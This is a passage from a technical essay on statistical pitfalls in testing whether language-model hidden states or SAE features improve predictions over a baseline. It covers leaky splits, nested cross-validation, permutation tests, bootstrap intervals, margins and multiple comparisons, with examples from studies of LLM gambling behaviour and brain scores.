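Later researchers have used the finding to interpret odd results. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions of test performance after removing sex, age and education, and concludes that these variables had leaked into the features. This is plausible because the variables correlate strongly with the outcome and there are many features. But the correction could instead have uncovered a signal, and a small improvement alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

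Lee and colleagues remove the covariates from the outcome and use a ridge readout, so this leak is unlikely to explain their scores. But it matters if you also residualise SAE features, as an earlier section suggested for recovering the partial R². SAE features are numerous and highly skewed, because nearly all of them are zero for any given decision. Suppose a regression predicts a feature's strength as 0.020 + 0.001 × balance. If the feature is zero, its residual is −0.075 when the balance is $55 and −0.090 when the balance is $70. The zeros contained no information about the balance, but a decision tree can recover it from the residuals. Steier's advice to use linear readouts on residualised activations therefore applies to SAE features too.

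### Shuffled splits and brain scores

The second parallel, which concerns the split, comes from neuroscience. Researchers have used the hidden states of language models to predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. They call the prediction's accuracy a brain score, and some have taken high scores as evidence that brains and language models process language in similar ways. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset.

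*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from that study. In the main one, people read passages of three or four sentences, and a scanner recorded their brain activity after each sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Because brain activity changes slowly, recordings from neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, much like rounds 6 and 7 of one game.

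To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor with no linguistic content. It gave every passage its own code and neighbouring sentences within a passage similar values. Under shuffled splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one and 62.7% in the other. In a dataset of people listening to stories, its R² was over 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

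They then kept each passage or story on one side of the split. GPT2-XL now predicted no better than chance for the stories. For the passages, the ranking of its layers nearly reversed. The early and late layers had scored best under shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best under the new ones. A leaky split can therefore mislead researchers about where in a model the information is, as well as how much there is.

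GPT2-XL still predicted some of the brain activity for the passages, so they compared it with simple features of the text. Sentence length, position in the passage and word embeddings that ignore context accounted for 81% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90% in the other. They also ran the nested test with brain activity as the outcome, adding GPT2-XL to a model that had these features and others for word sense and sentence structure. This raised R² only from 0.0268 to 0.0319 in the first experiment and from 0.0425 to 0.0449 in the second.

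Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that language models might have a larger advantage in datasets with much more data per person. Guo and colleagues have since tested a dataset of this kind, with about six hours of recordings from each of eight people. They held out six or seven whole stories at a time and chose the ridge penalty inside each training fold. SAE features related to meaning predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.194 for ratings of individual words on scales such as concreteness and emotional tone. Features from a language model can therefore clearly outperform a simple baseline even with a strict split. However, the ratings do not cover sentence length or position, so it is unclear how much of the difference those two factors would explain.

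A researcher can easily adapt the predictor without linguistic content to the slot machine by giving each game an arbitrary code, adding that code to the baseline in place of the hidden state, and running the nested test. If data from the same game appear in different folds, any gain measures how much recognising the game improves prediction. If whole games are held out, the code should not improve prediction, and a gain would suggest a mistake in the split.

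### What to refit in each training fold

Choosing settings by their held-out scores is also leakage. Di Cicco avoided it in his study of programming tasks by selecting the layer and the penalty through a second cross-validation within the training tasks. He then refitted the readout on all the training tasks and scored it once on the held-out tasks. Over 50 splits, the selected layer was layer 30 in 16, layer 29 in 13 and another layer in 21. His AUROC of 0.881 therefore measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Lee and colleagues chose layer 22 once, using held-out scores on the same data, which may inflate their results slightly.

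Some parts of the analysis can stay fixed. The language model and a publicly released SAE dictionary did not learn from these bets, and a calculation that uses a single decision, such as the reciprocal of its balance, cannot carry information between folds. After assigning whole games to folds, the researcher should refit everything else on the training games alone, in this order:

1. The means and standard deviations used to scale the covariates and internal features.
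2. Any covariate that depends on other decisions in the sample, such as the average bet under a prompt condition or the word weights in a text baseline.
3. The deconfounder, if there is one. Its predictions for the training bets should come from trees that did not use those bets.
4. The regressions that remove covariates from the internal features, if the analysis includes this step.
5. The selection of SAE features, or any other method that reduces the number of columns.
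6. The choice of layer, number of features and penalties, for the baseline and the full model alike. This requires inner folds that also keep games together, with steps 1 to 5 repeated inside each.
7. The baseline and the full model themselves, fitted with the chosen settings on all the training games before the researcher scores either one on the held-out games.

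## Telling a small gain from noise

Useless features rarely produce a gain of exactly zero, even when nothing leaks between the folds. To judge a gain of, say, 0.01, a researcher needs to know what gain useless features would produce in the same analysis and how much the measured gain would change with a different set of games.

### What useless features do to R²

Because an ordinary least-squares regression can ignore any column, its gain on the training data is never negative. In practice it is nearly always positive, since a column of random numbers will line up slightly with the errors that the baseline left. With n independent decisions and p covariates, k columns of pure noise raise the in-sample R² by an average of

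(1 − R²(baseline model)) × k / (n − p − 1).

Suppose Gemma's 12,246 slot machine bets were independent of each other. The baseline has 65 covariates and an R² of 0.14, and the researcher adds 200 columns of noise. The average rise is

0.86 × 200 / 12,180 = 0.014.

Bets from the same game are not independent, which makes the rise larger. In the extreme case, where every bet in a game is a copy of the others, the data contain only 1,596 separate observations, one per game. The same formula then gives 0.86 × 200 / 1,530 = 0.11.

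Selecting the features that fit best raises the in-sample R² further. If a dictionary held 131,072 independent noise features, the 200 that correlated most strongly with the baseline's errors would have squared correlations about 12 times the average. If those 200 were chosen using all 12,246 independent bets, adding them to the baseline would raise the in-sample R² by about 0.14, as much as all 65 covariates explain.

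Weights fitted to noise add error on held-out data. With five folds, each model trains on about 9,800 bets, and the formula for held-out error from the section on covariates gives an expected gain of −0.018 for 200 noise columns with no selection or penalty. A strong ridge penalty shrinks the weights, which moves the expected gain towards zero but does not make it positive.

A held-out gain of zero is therefore better than useless features usually produce. Even features that truly explain another 1% of the variance could have a negative gain. If that 1% were spread over 200 unpenalised columns, the expected gain would be about −0.008 with 9,800 training bets and would reach zero at roughly 17,000.

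### Correcting for the cost of estimation

Economists encounter this problem when they test whether an extra variable improves a forecast. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a correction. Let y be the actual outcome, b the baseline's prediction and f the full model's prediction. For each held-out case, they compute

(y − b)² − (y − f)² + (b − f)².

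The first two terms are the usual comparison of squared errors. The third adds back the amount by which a useless shift in the prediction is expected to increase the error. Suppose a bet has a ratio of 0.30, the baseline predicts 0.20, and a useless feature moves the full model's prediction by 0.04, up or down with equal probability:

| Full model's prediction | Baseline's squared error | Full model's squared error | Difference | Corrected difference |
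|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | +0.0064 | +0.0080 |
| 0.16 | 0.0100 | 0.0196 | −0.0096 | −0.0080 |

The uncorrected differences average −0.0016, which makes the full model look worse, while the corrected ones average zero. The corrected difference equals 2(y − b)(f − b), so it is positive whenever the full model moves the prediction toward the actual bet, even if it overshoots.

The researcher tests the improvement by dividing the average corrected difference by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Clark and West tried the method in 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variables were useless, so a test at the 10% level should have given a false positive 10% of the time. The median rate was about 8% with the correction and below 1% without it, which means the uncorrected test finds an improvement far too rarely.

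Applying the method to hidden states carries some risk. Clark and West studied least-squares forecasts of time series and justified their critical values partly with tables that cover at most 20 extra predictors, whereas a full model may add 200 selected features or several thousand penalised columns. The standard error also has to allow for errors within the same game being similar.

The corrected difference helps show whether the features contain any extra signal. A monitor's value depends on the ordinary, uncorrected gain, because the monitor has to use the weights it has, including their errors.

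### An interval for the gain

The gain is a difference between two scores on the same decisions, and its uncertainty is usually much smaller than that of either score. A test set with many erratic bets lowers both scores together. Suppose each R² has a standard error of 0.010 and the two have a correlation of 0.95 across possible test sets. The standard error of the gain is then

√(0.010² + 0.010² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.010²) = 0.003.

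Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.014, and a real gain of 0.01 would look like noise.

A bootstrap preserves this pairing. It imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the data at hand:

1. Save both models' predictions for every held-out bet.
2. Draw 1,596 games at random from the 1,596 in the data, allowing repeats, and take all the bets of each game drawn.
3. Compute both R² scores on these bets, and subtract.
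4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gains is the interval.

Resampling single bets instead of whole games would make the interval too narrow. If the difference in squared errors has a correlation of 0.3 between bets in the same game, and a game has nearly eight bets, the variance of the average is about three times what it would be for independent bets, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. In their study of story events, Jung and colleagues likewise resampled whole stories, and they compared the hidden states with the text baselines on the same resampled stories.

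This interval treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different games. A researcher can include this variation by refitting both models on every resample. Copies of one game must then stay in the same fold, or the test data will contain games from the training set.

### Why five folds give a poor standard error

Many studies report a score with its standard error over the folds. With five folds, this is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by √5. This formula assumes that the scores are independent, but they are not, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their data, and each fold is used once for testing and four times for training.

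Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that any estimate of the variance of a cross-validation result from a single run will be wrong on average for some kinds of data. Simple estimates can be much too small.

If each of five folds has a score with variance v, and any two scores have covariance c, the true variance of their average is v/5 + 4c/5. The usual formula, which divides the sample variance of the scores by five, gives v/5 − c/5 on average. With a correlation of 0.2 between folds, the true variance is 0.36v and the formula gives 0.16v, so the true standard error is 1.5 times the reported one.

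Five scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Suppose the true score is zero, and a researcher accepts any mean score above twice the standard error estimated from the folds. If the fold scores are independent and normally distributed, this rule gives a false positive about 6% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the standard error were known exactly. If the fold scores have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the rate rises to about 13%.

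Lee and colleagues use this rule as one of two conditions for saying that a readout recovers an outcome. The other is a permutation test, described below. Of their 18 scores at layer 22, four fail the rule:

| Model, game and target | R² | Fold standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, investment game, loss chasing | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Gemma, investment game, extreme betting | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel, extreme betting | −0.022 | 0.011 |
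| LLaMA, investment game, loss chasing | 0.021 | 0.045 |

Most of the other 14 scores are so many standard errors above zero that a correction of 1.5 would make no difference. Gemma's slot machine betting ratio, for example, has an R² of 0.167 and a standard error of 0.006. The rule's weakness matters for scores close to the threshold, where a small gain is likely to fall.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, computed the standard error as if the individual prediction errors were independent. They used a deliberately hard case, with 90 observations, 1,000 features and ten folds. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To miss only 10%, they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

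To address this, they estimate how far cross-validation's estimate is from the true error. They set aside one fold, run ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and compare its estimate with the error on the held-out fold. They repeat this over many random splits, average the squared differences, and subtract the part caused by the limited size of the held-out fold. The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. They call the procedure nested cross-validation, although it serves a different purpose from the inner folds used for tuning. In their experiments, it gave intervals with roughly the right coverage.

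A researcher could apply this procedure to the difference between the two models' squared errors, with whole games as the units. But it requires a great many refits and was not developed for comparing models. The paper does cite work showing that comparing two models is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of one.

Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted to the data. A cross-validated gain is therefore mainly evidence about the procedure for training a readout, and the particular readout that an organisation installs in its monitor could do somewhat better or worse.

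### Intervals that allow for zero importance

Williamson and colleagues define the importance of a group of variables as the predictive performance lost when the group is left out, and their framework provides confidence intervals for it. These intervals work with flexible learners and are straightforward when the true importance is clearly positive, but they can fail when it is zero.

If the internal states add no predictive information, the best full model and the best baseline make identical predictions, so the main source of random variation cancels in the difference between their scores. The remaining variation comes from imperfect fitting, which the usual standard error formula ignores. As the data grow, the estimated gain and its estimated standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. A test may then produce too many false positives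 or almost none, depending on the learning algorithms used.

Their solution is to score the two models on separate parts of the data. The researcher estimates the full model's R² on one half of the games and the baseline's on the other, using cross-validation within each half, and computes

t = (R²(full model) − R²(baseline model) − β) / √(SE²(full model) + SE²(baseline model)).

Here β is the largest importance the researcher would consider negligible, and setting β = 0 tests for any importance. The two scores now vary independently, so the denominator cannot become zero.

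Using separate halves of the data also removes the pairing that made the estimate of the gain precise. In the earlier example, each R² had a standard error of 0.010 on all the data. On half the data it is about 0.014, so the gain has a standard error of 0.020 instead of 0.003. The test would miss a true gain of 0.02 about three-quarters of the time. For small gains, a paired interval with a permutation test will usually be more informative, although it doesn't have the same theoretical guarantee.

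### Choosing what to shuffle

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the data to break a link in it, reruns the analysis each time, and counts how many shuffled datasets score at least as high as the real data. The conclusion depends on which link the shuffling breaks.

For their main readouts, Lee and colleagues shuffled the outcomes in blocks of whole games. Of the 18 scores, 17 were higher than the scores from all 200 shuffles. The exception was Gemma's extreme betting on the mystery wheel, where about 29% of the shuffles gave a score at least as high.

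Scoring above shuffled data shows that something in the features is related to the outcome. This test is easy to pass, because shuffled data usually score below zero. When Lee and colleagues tested yes-or-no loss chasing on unseen prompt conditions, the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was negative in all six combinations of model and game, ranging from −0.061 to −0.006. A readout with an R² of zero would have passed, although it predicts no better than guessing the mean.

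Shuffling the outcome is also the wrong comparison for a gain. It breaks the link between the covariates and the bets, so the baseline fails along with the full model. This shows how the models perform when nothing predicts the bets, but the nested test requires a comparison with the case where only the covariates predict them. The shuffled data must preserve how both the bets and the hidden states relate to the covariates, and break only the remaining link between the hidden states and the bets.

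One way to do this is to alter the baseline's errors:

1. Fit the baseline to the real bets and save its residuals.
2. For each game, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of all its residuals; on tails, leave them alone.
3. Add the residuals back to the baseline's predictions to make a set of artificial bets.
4. Run the entire nested test on these bets, including feature selection and tuning, and record the gain.
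5. Repeat, and compare the real gain with the recorded ones.

Reversing the signs of all the errors in a game together preserves their similarity within the game. But it assumes that errors above and below the prediction are equally likely, which is doubtful when most bets are small and a few are large. Exchanging errors between games of the same length avoids that assumption.

The baseline's own predictions generated the bets in the artificial data, so the baseline has exactly the right form for that data. The test therefore rules out chance as the explanation for a small gain, but not a badly specified baseline.

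Lee and colleagues also ran a partly conditional control, in which they shuffled outcomes within balance bins and within games:

| Model, game and target | Real R² | Average of 20 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine, yes-or-no loss chasing | 0.246 | −0.065 |
| LLaMA, slot machine, yes-or-no loss chasing | 0.345 | −0.107 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel, betting ratio | 0.058 | −0.099 |
| LLaMA, mystery wheel, betting ratio | 0.069 | −0.123 |

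A readout that reflected only which game was being played, or the rough size of the balance, would be unlikely to beat these controls so clearly. But shuffling within a game also breaks the outcome's link to the last result and the current streak. A readout that reflected only a recent loss could therefore pass, so passing does not show that the readout predicts better than a log containing the history of play.

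Simulated nulls can also expose a wrong assumption about chance. Sion planned to test readouts on pairs of worlds, where each world had two possible answers and the correct answer differed between the two. He initially assumed that a readout would get both right 25% of the time by chance. But a readout that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, in random order, gets both right half the time. Sion found this in simulations before he recorded any activations for that experiment, and he switched to measuring accuracy in single worlds, where chance is 50%.

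### Random features as a control

Another control replaces the internal features with random ones. In their study of brain recordings, Guo and colleagues compared SAE features related to meaning with ten random sets of the same number of features, and with random sets that had the same total variance. The features related to meaning predicted brain activity significantly better than the sets matched in variance.

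Matching the number of columns is necessary because more columns give a readout more chances to find a signal and to fit noise. Variance matters because ridge regression in effect penalises columns with small values more heavily. Standardising every column first removes the differences in variance, but features can still differ in how often they are active. A feature active in five of 12,246 bets offers much less to learn from than one active in half of them.

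Adding columns of random numbers shows how much extra columns change the score by themselves. Comparing the selected SAE features with a random set from the same dictionary tests whether the selection mattered. The random set may contain plenty of information about the bet, so a selected set that fails to beat it could still improve on the log.

Reassigning the hidden states to the wrong games gives good noise columns for the nested test, because they keep their variance, sparsity and correlations with one another. Reassignment also breaks their relation to the log, so this control checks how much extra columns harm prediction and does not replace the altered-residuals test. If the real analysis selects 200 features from 131,072, the control must run the same selection on the reassigned features.

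### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test's p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The real data count as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. Its floor depends only on the number of shuffles:

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 20 | .048 |
| 30 | .032 |
| 200 | .005 |
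| 10,000 | .0001 |

All four of Lee and colleagues' comparisons with 20 controls have p = .048, the lowest value possible with that many controls. It means only that the real score beat all 20, so it shouldn't be read as a narrow success at the 5% level. The gaps were between 0.157 and 0.451, so more controls would probably have given much smaller p-values. Their 17 results at p ≤ .005 are also at the lowest possible value, so the p-values can't be used to tell which result is strongest. Researchers should report the real score and the spread of the shuffled scores alongside the p-value.

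### Setting a margin

With enough data, any gain above zero becomes statistically significant. A gain of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.003 over 1,596 games is indistinguishable from noise. With 16 times as many games, the standard error would be about 0.00075 and the same gain would be highly significant, but no more useful. Williamson and colleagues therefore recommend testing against a threshold above zero, which β sets in their formula.

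This threshold, the margin, should depend on the intended use. Suppose a monitor flags the 10% of bets with the highest predicted ratios for review. The better the predictions, the larger the flagged bets will be. The table assumes that bets and predictions are roughly normally distributed, that the betting ratio has a standard deviation of 0.092, and that the baseline has an R² of 0.14.

| Gain | Full R² | How far flagged bets exceed the average bet |
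|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.14 | 6.0% of the balance |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 6.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 7.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 7.9% |

If the organisation decides that recording activations is worth the cost only when flagged bets are larger by at least another 1% of the balance, the margin is 0.05. A cheaper recording system or more serious consequences would justify a lower margin.

A claim about encoding needs a different margin, based on how large a spurious gain the baseline's defects could produce. If an imperfectly measured cause could produce a gain of 0.022, as in the earlier example, a gain of 0.02 is weak evidence for encoding even if its p-value is very small.

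The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the gain. The result then depends on where the interval lies. With a margin of 0.02:

| Gain | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.028 to 0.052 | Large enough to be useful |
| 0.024 | 0.012 to 0.036 | Above zero, but possibly too small to be useful |
| 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.016 | Above zero, but too small to be useful |
| 0.010 | −0.012 to 0.032 | Could be zero or useful; more data needed |
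| −0.004 | −0.012 to 0.004 | No useful gain from this full model |

The gain of 0.010 means different things in the two cases. In the first, the data are precise enough to rule out a useful gain, so the test is negative for the monitor even though the effect is statistically significant. In the second, the researcher has learned very little. Describing both results as "not above the margin" would hide this difference.

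### Many layers, outcomes and models

A study with two models, three games and three targets has 18 results at each layer. If all the features were useless and the tests were independent, testing each result at the 5% level would give a 60% chance of at least one false positive. Trying several layers and reporting the best one raises that chance further. Among 40 independent versions of the full model with no true gain, the best result would be about 2.2 standard errors above the average by chance.

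The simplest protection is to specify one main comparison in advance, including its model, game, target and baseline, and to choose the layer without using the test data. Jung and colleagues used separate validation stories to choose one layer per model before comparing it with the text baselines.

When there are several main results, Holm's method controls the chance of any false positive. The researcher orders the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Jung and colleagues applied the method to a family of 120 tests. All eight comparisons for the next event (four models, each against two text baselines) had an adjusted p-value of .012. This corresponds to an unadjusted p-value of about .0001, and a resampling test needs about 10,000 draws to reach a value that small.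 With 200 draws, the smallest adjusted p-value in that family would have been about .6.

The same floor on p-values affects the betting study. Across 18 tests, Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be at most .0028, which takes at least 359 shuffles. Lee and colleagues used 200, so they could not have met this threshold however strong the signal was. This hardly matters for their overall conclusion, because the features beat all 200 shuffles in 17 of the 18 tests, and useless features would do so in about 0.09 tests on average.

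Holm's method can be too strict when the tests are closely related, such as tests at neighbouring layers. A permutation test can account for this if the researcher tests every layer and outcome on each shuffled dataset and records only the largest gain. If the outcomes differ in precision, the researcher divides each gain by its standard error before picking the largest. The largest gain on the real data then has to exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled datasets.

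A researcher screening thousands of SAE features may do better to accept some false positives and limit the false discovery rate, which is their expected share among the selected features. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) takes this approach, with theory adapted from Williamson and colleagues. The selected features are only candidates, and the researcher still has to measure their joint gain on new games.

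### Checking that the test could have found something

A null result means little if the test would also have missed a real signal. Sion states the general principle that failing to detect something limits what one can say about the instrument and the cases tested, but does not show that the thing is absent. The researcher can measure the nested test's sensitivity by planting a signal of known size.

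1. Make artificial bets with no extra link to the hidden states, using the altered residuals described above.
2. Choose a direction in the hidden state and remove what the covariates can predict of it. Scale the remainder, z, to a variance of 1.
3. Add c × z to the artificial bets, with c chosen so that z accounts for a share of the variance equal to the margin.
4. Run the entire test and record whether it finds a gain.
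5. Repeat with new artificial bets and other directions. The share of successes is the test's power.

For a margin of 0.02 and a betting ratio with a variance of 0.0084, c is about 0.013. The bet is then larger by 1.3% of the balance for each standard deviation that the hidden state lies further along the direction. If the test detects this signal in 90% of the trials, a null result on the real bets is good evidence against a readable signal of that size, but it is very weak evidence if the detection rate is only 30%.

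The planted signal should resemble the one the researcher hopes to find. Ridge regression easily picks up a direction in which the hidden states vary a lot, but its penalty may suppress a direction in which they vary little. Planting a signal in a rare SAE feature tests whether the selection step would keep that feature. If the test passes for high-variance directions but fails for low-variance ones, the researcher can rule out only a high-variance signal.

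Some of the weak results in the betting study probably reflect low power. One is for Gemma's extreme betting on the mystery wheel, where such bets were very rare. Another is for LLaMA's loss chasing in the investment game, where the R² and its standard error are compatible with either no signal or a fairly strong one. Lee and colleagues point out that loss chasing varies little in that game. The score of 0.157 for the yes-or-no version of the measure suggests some signal.
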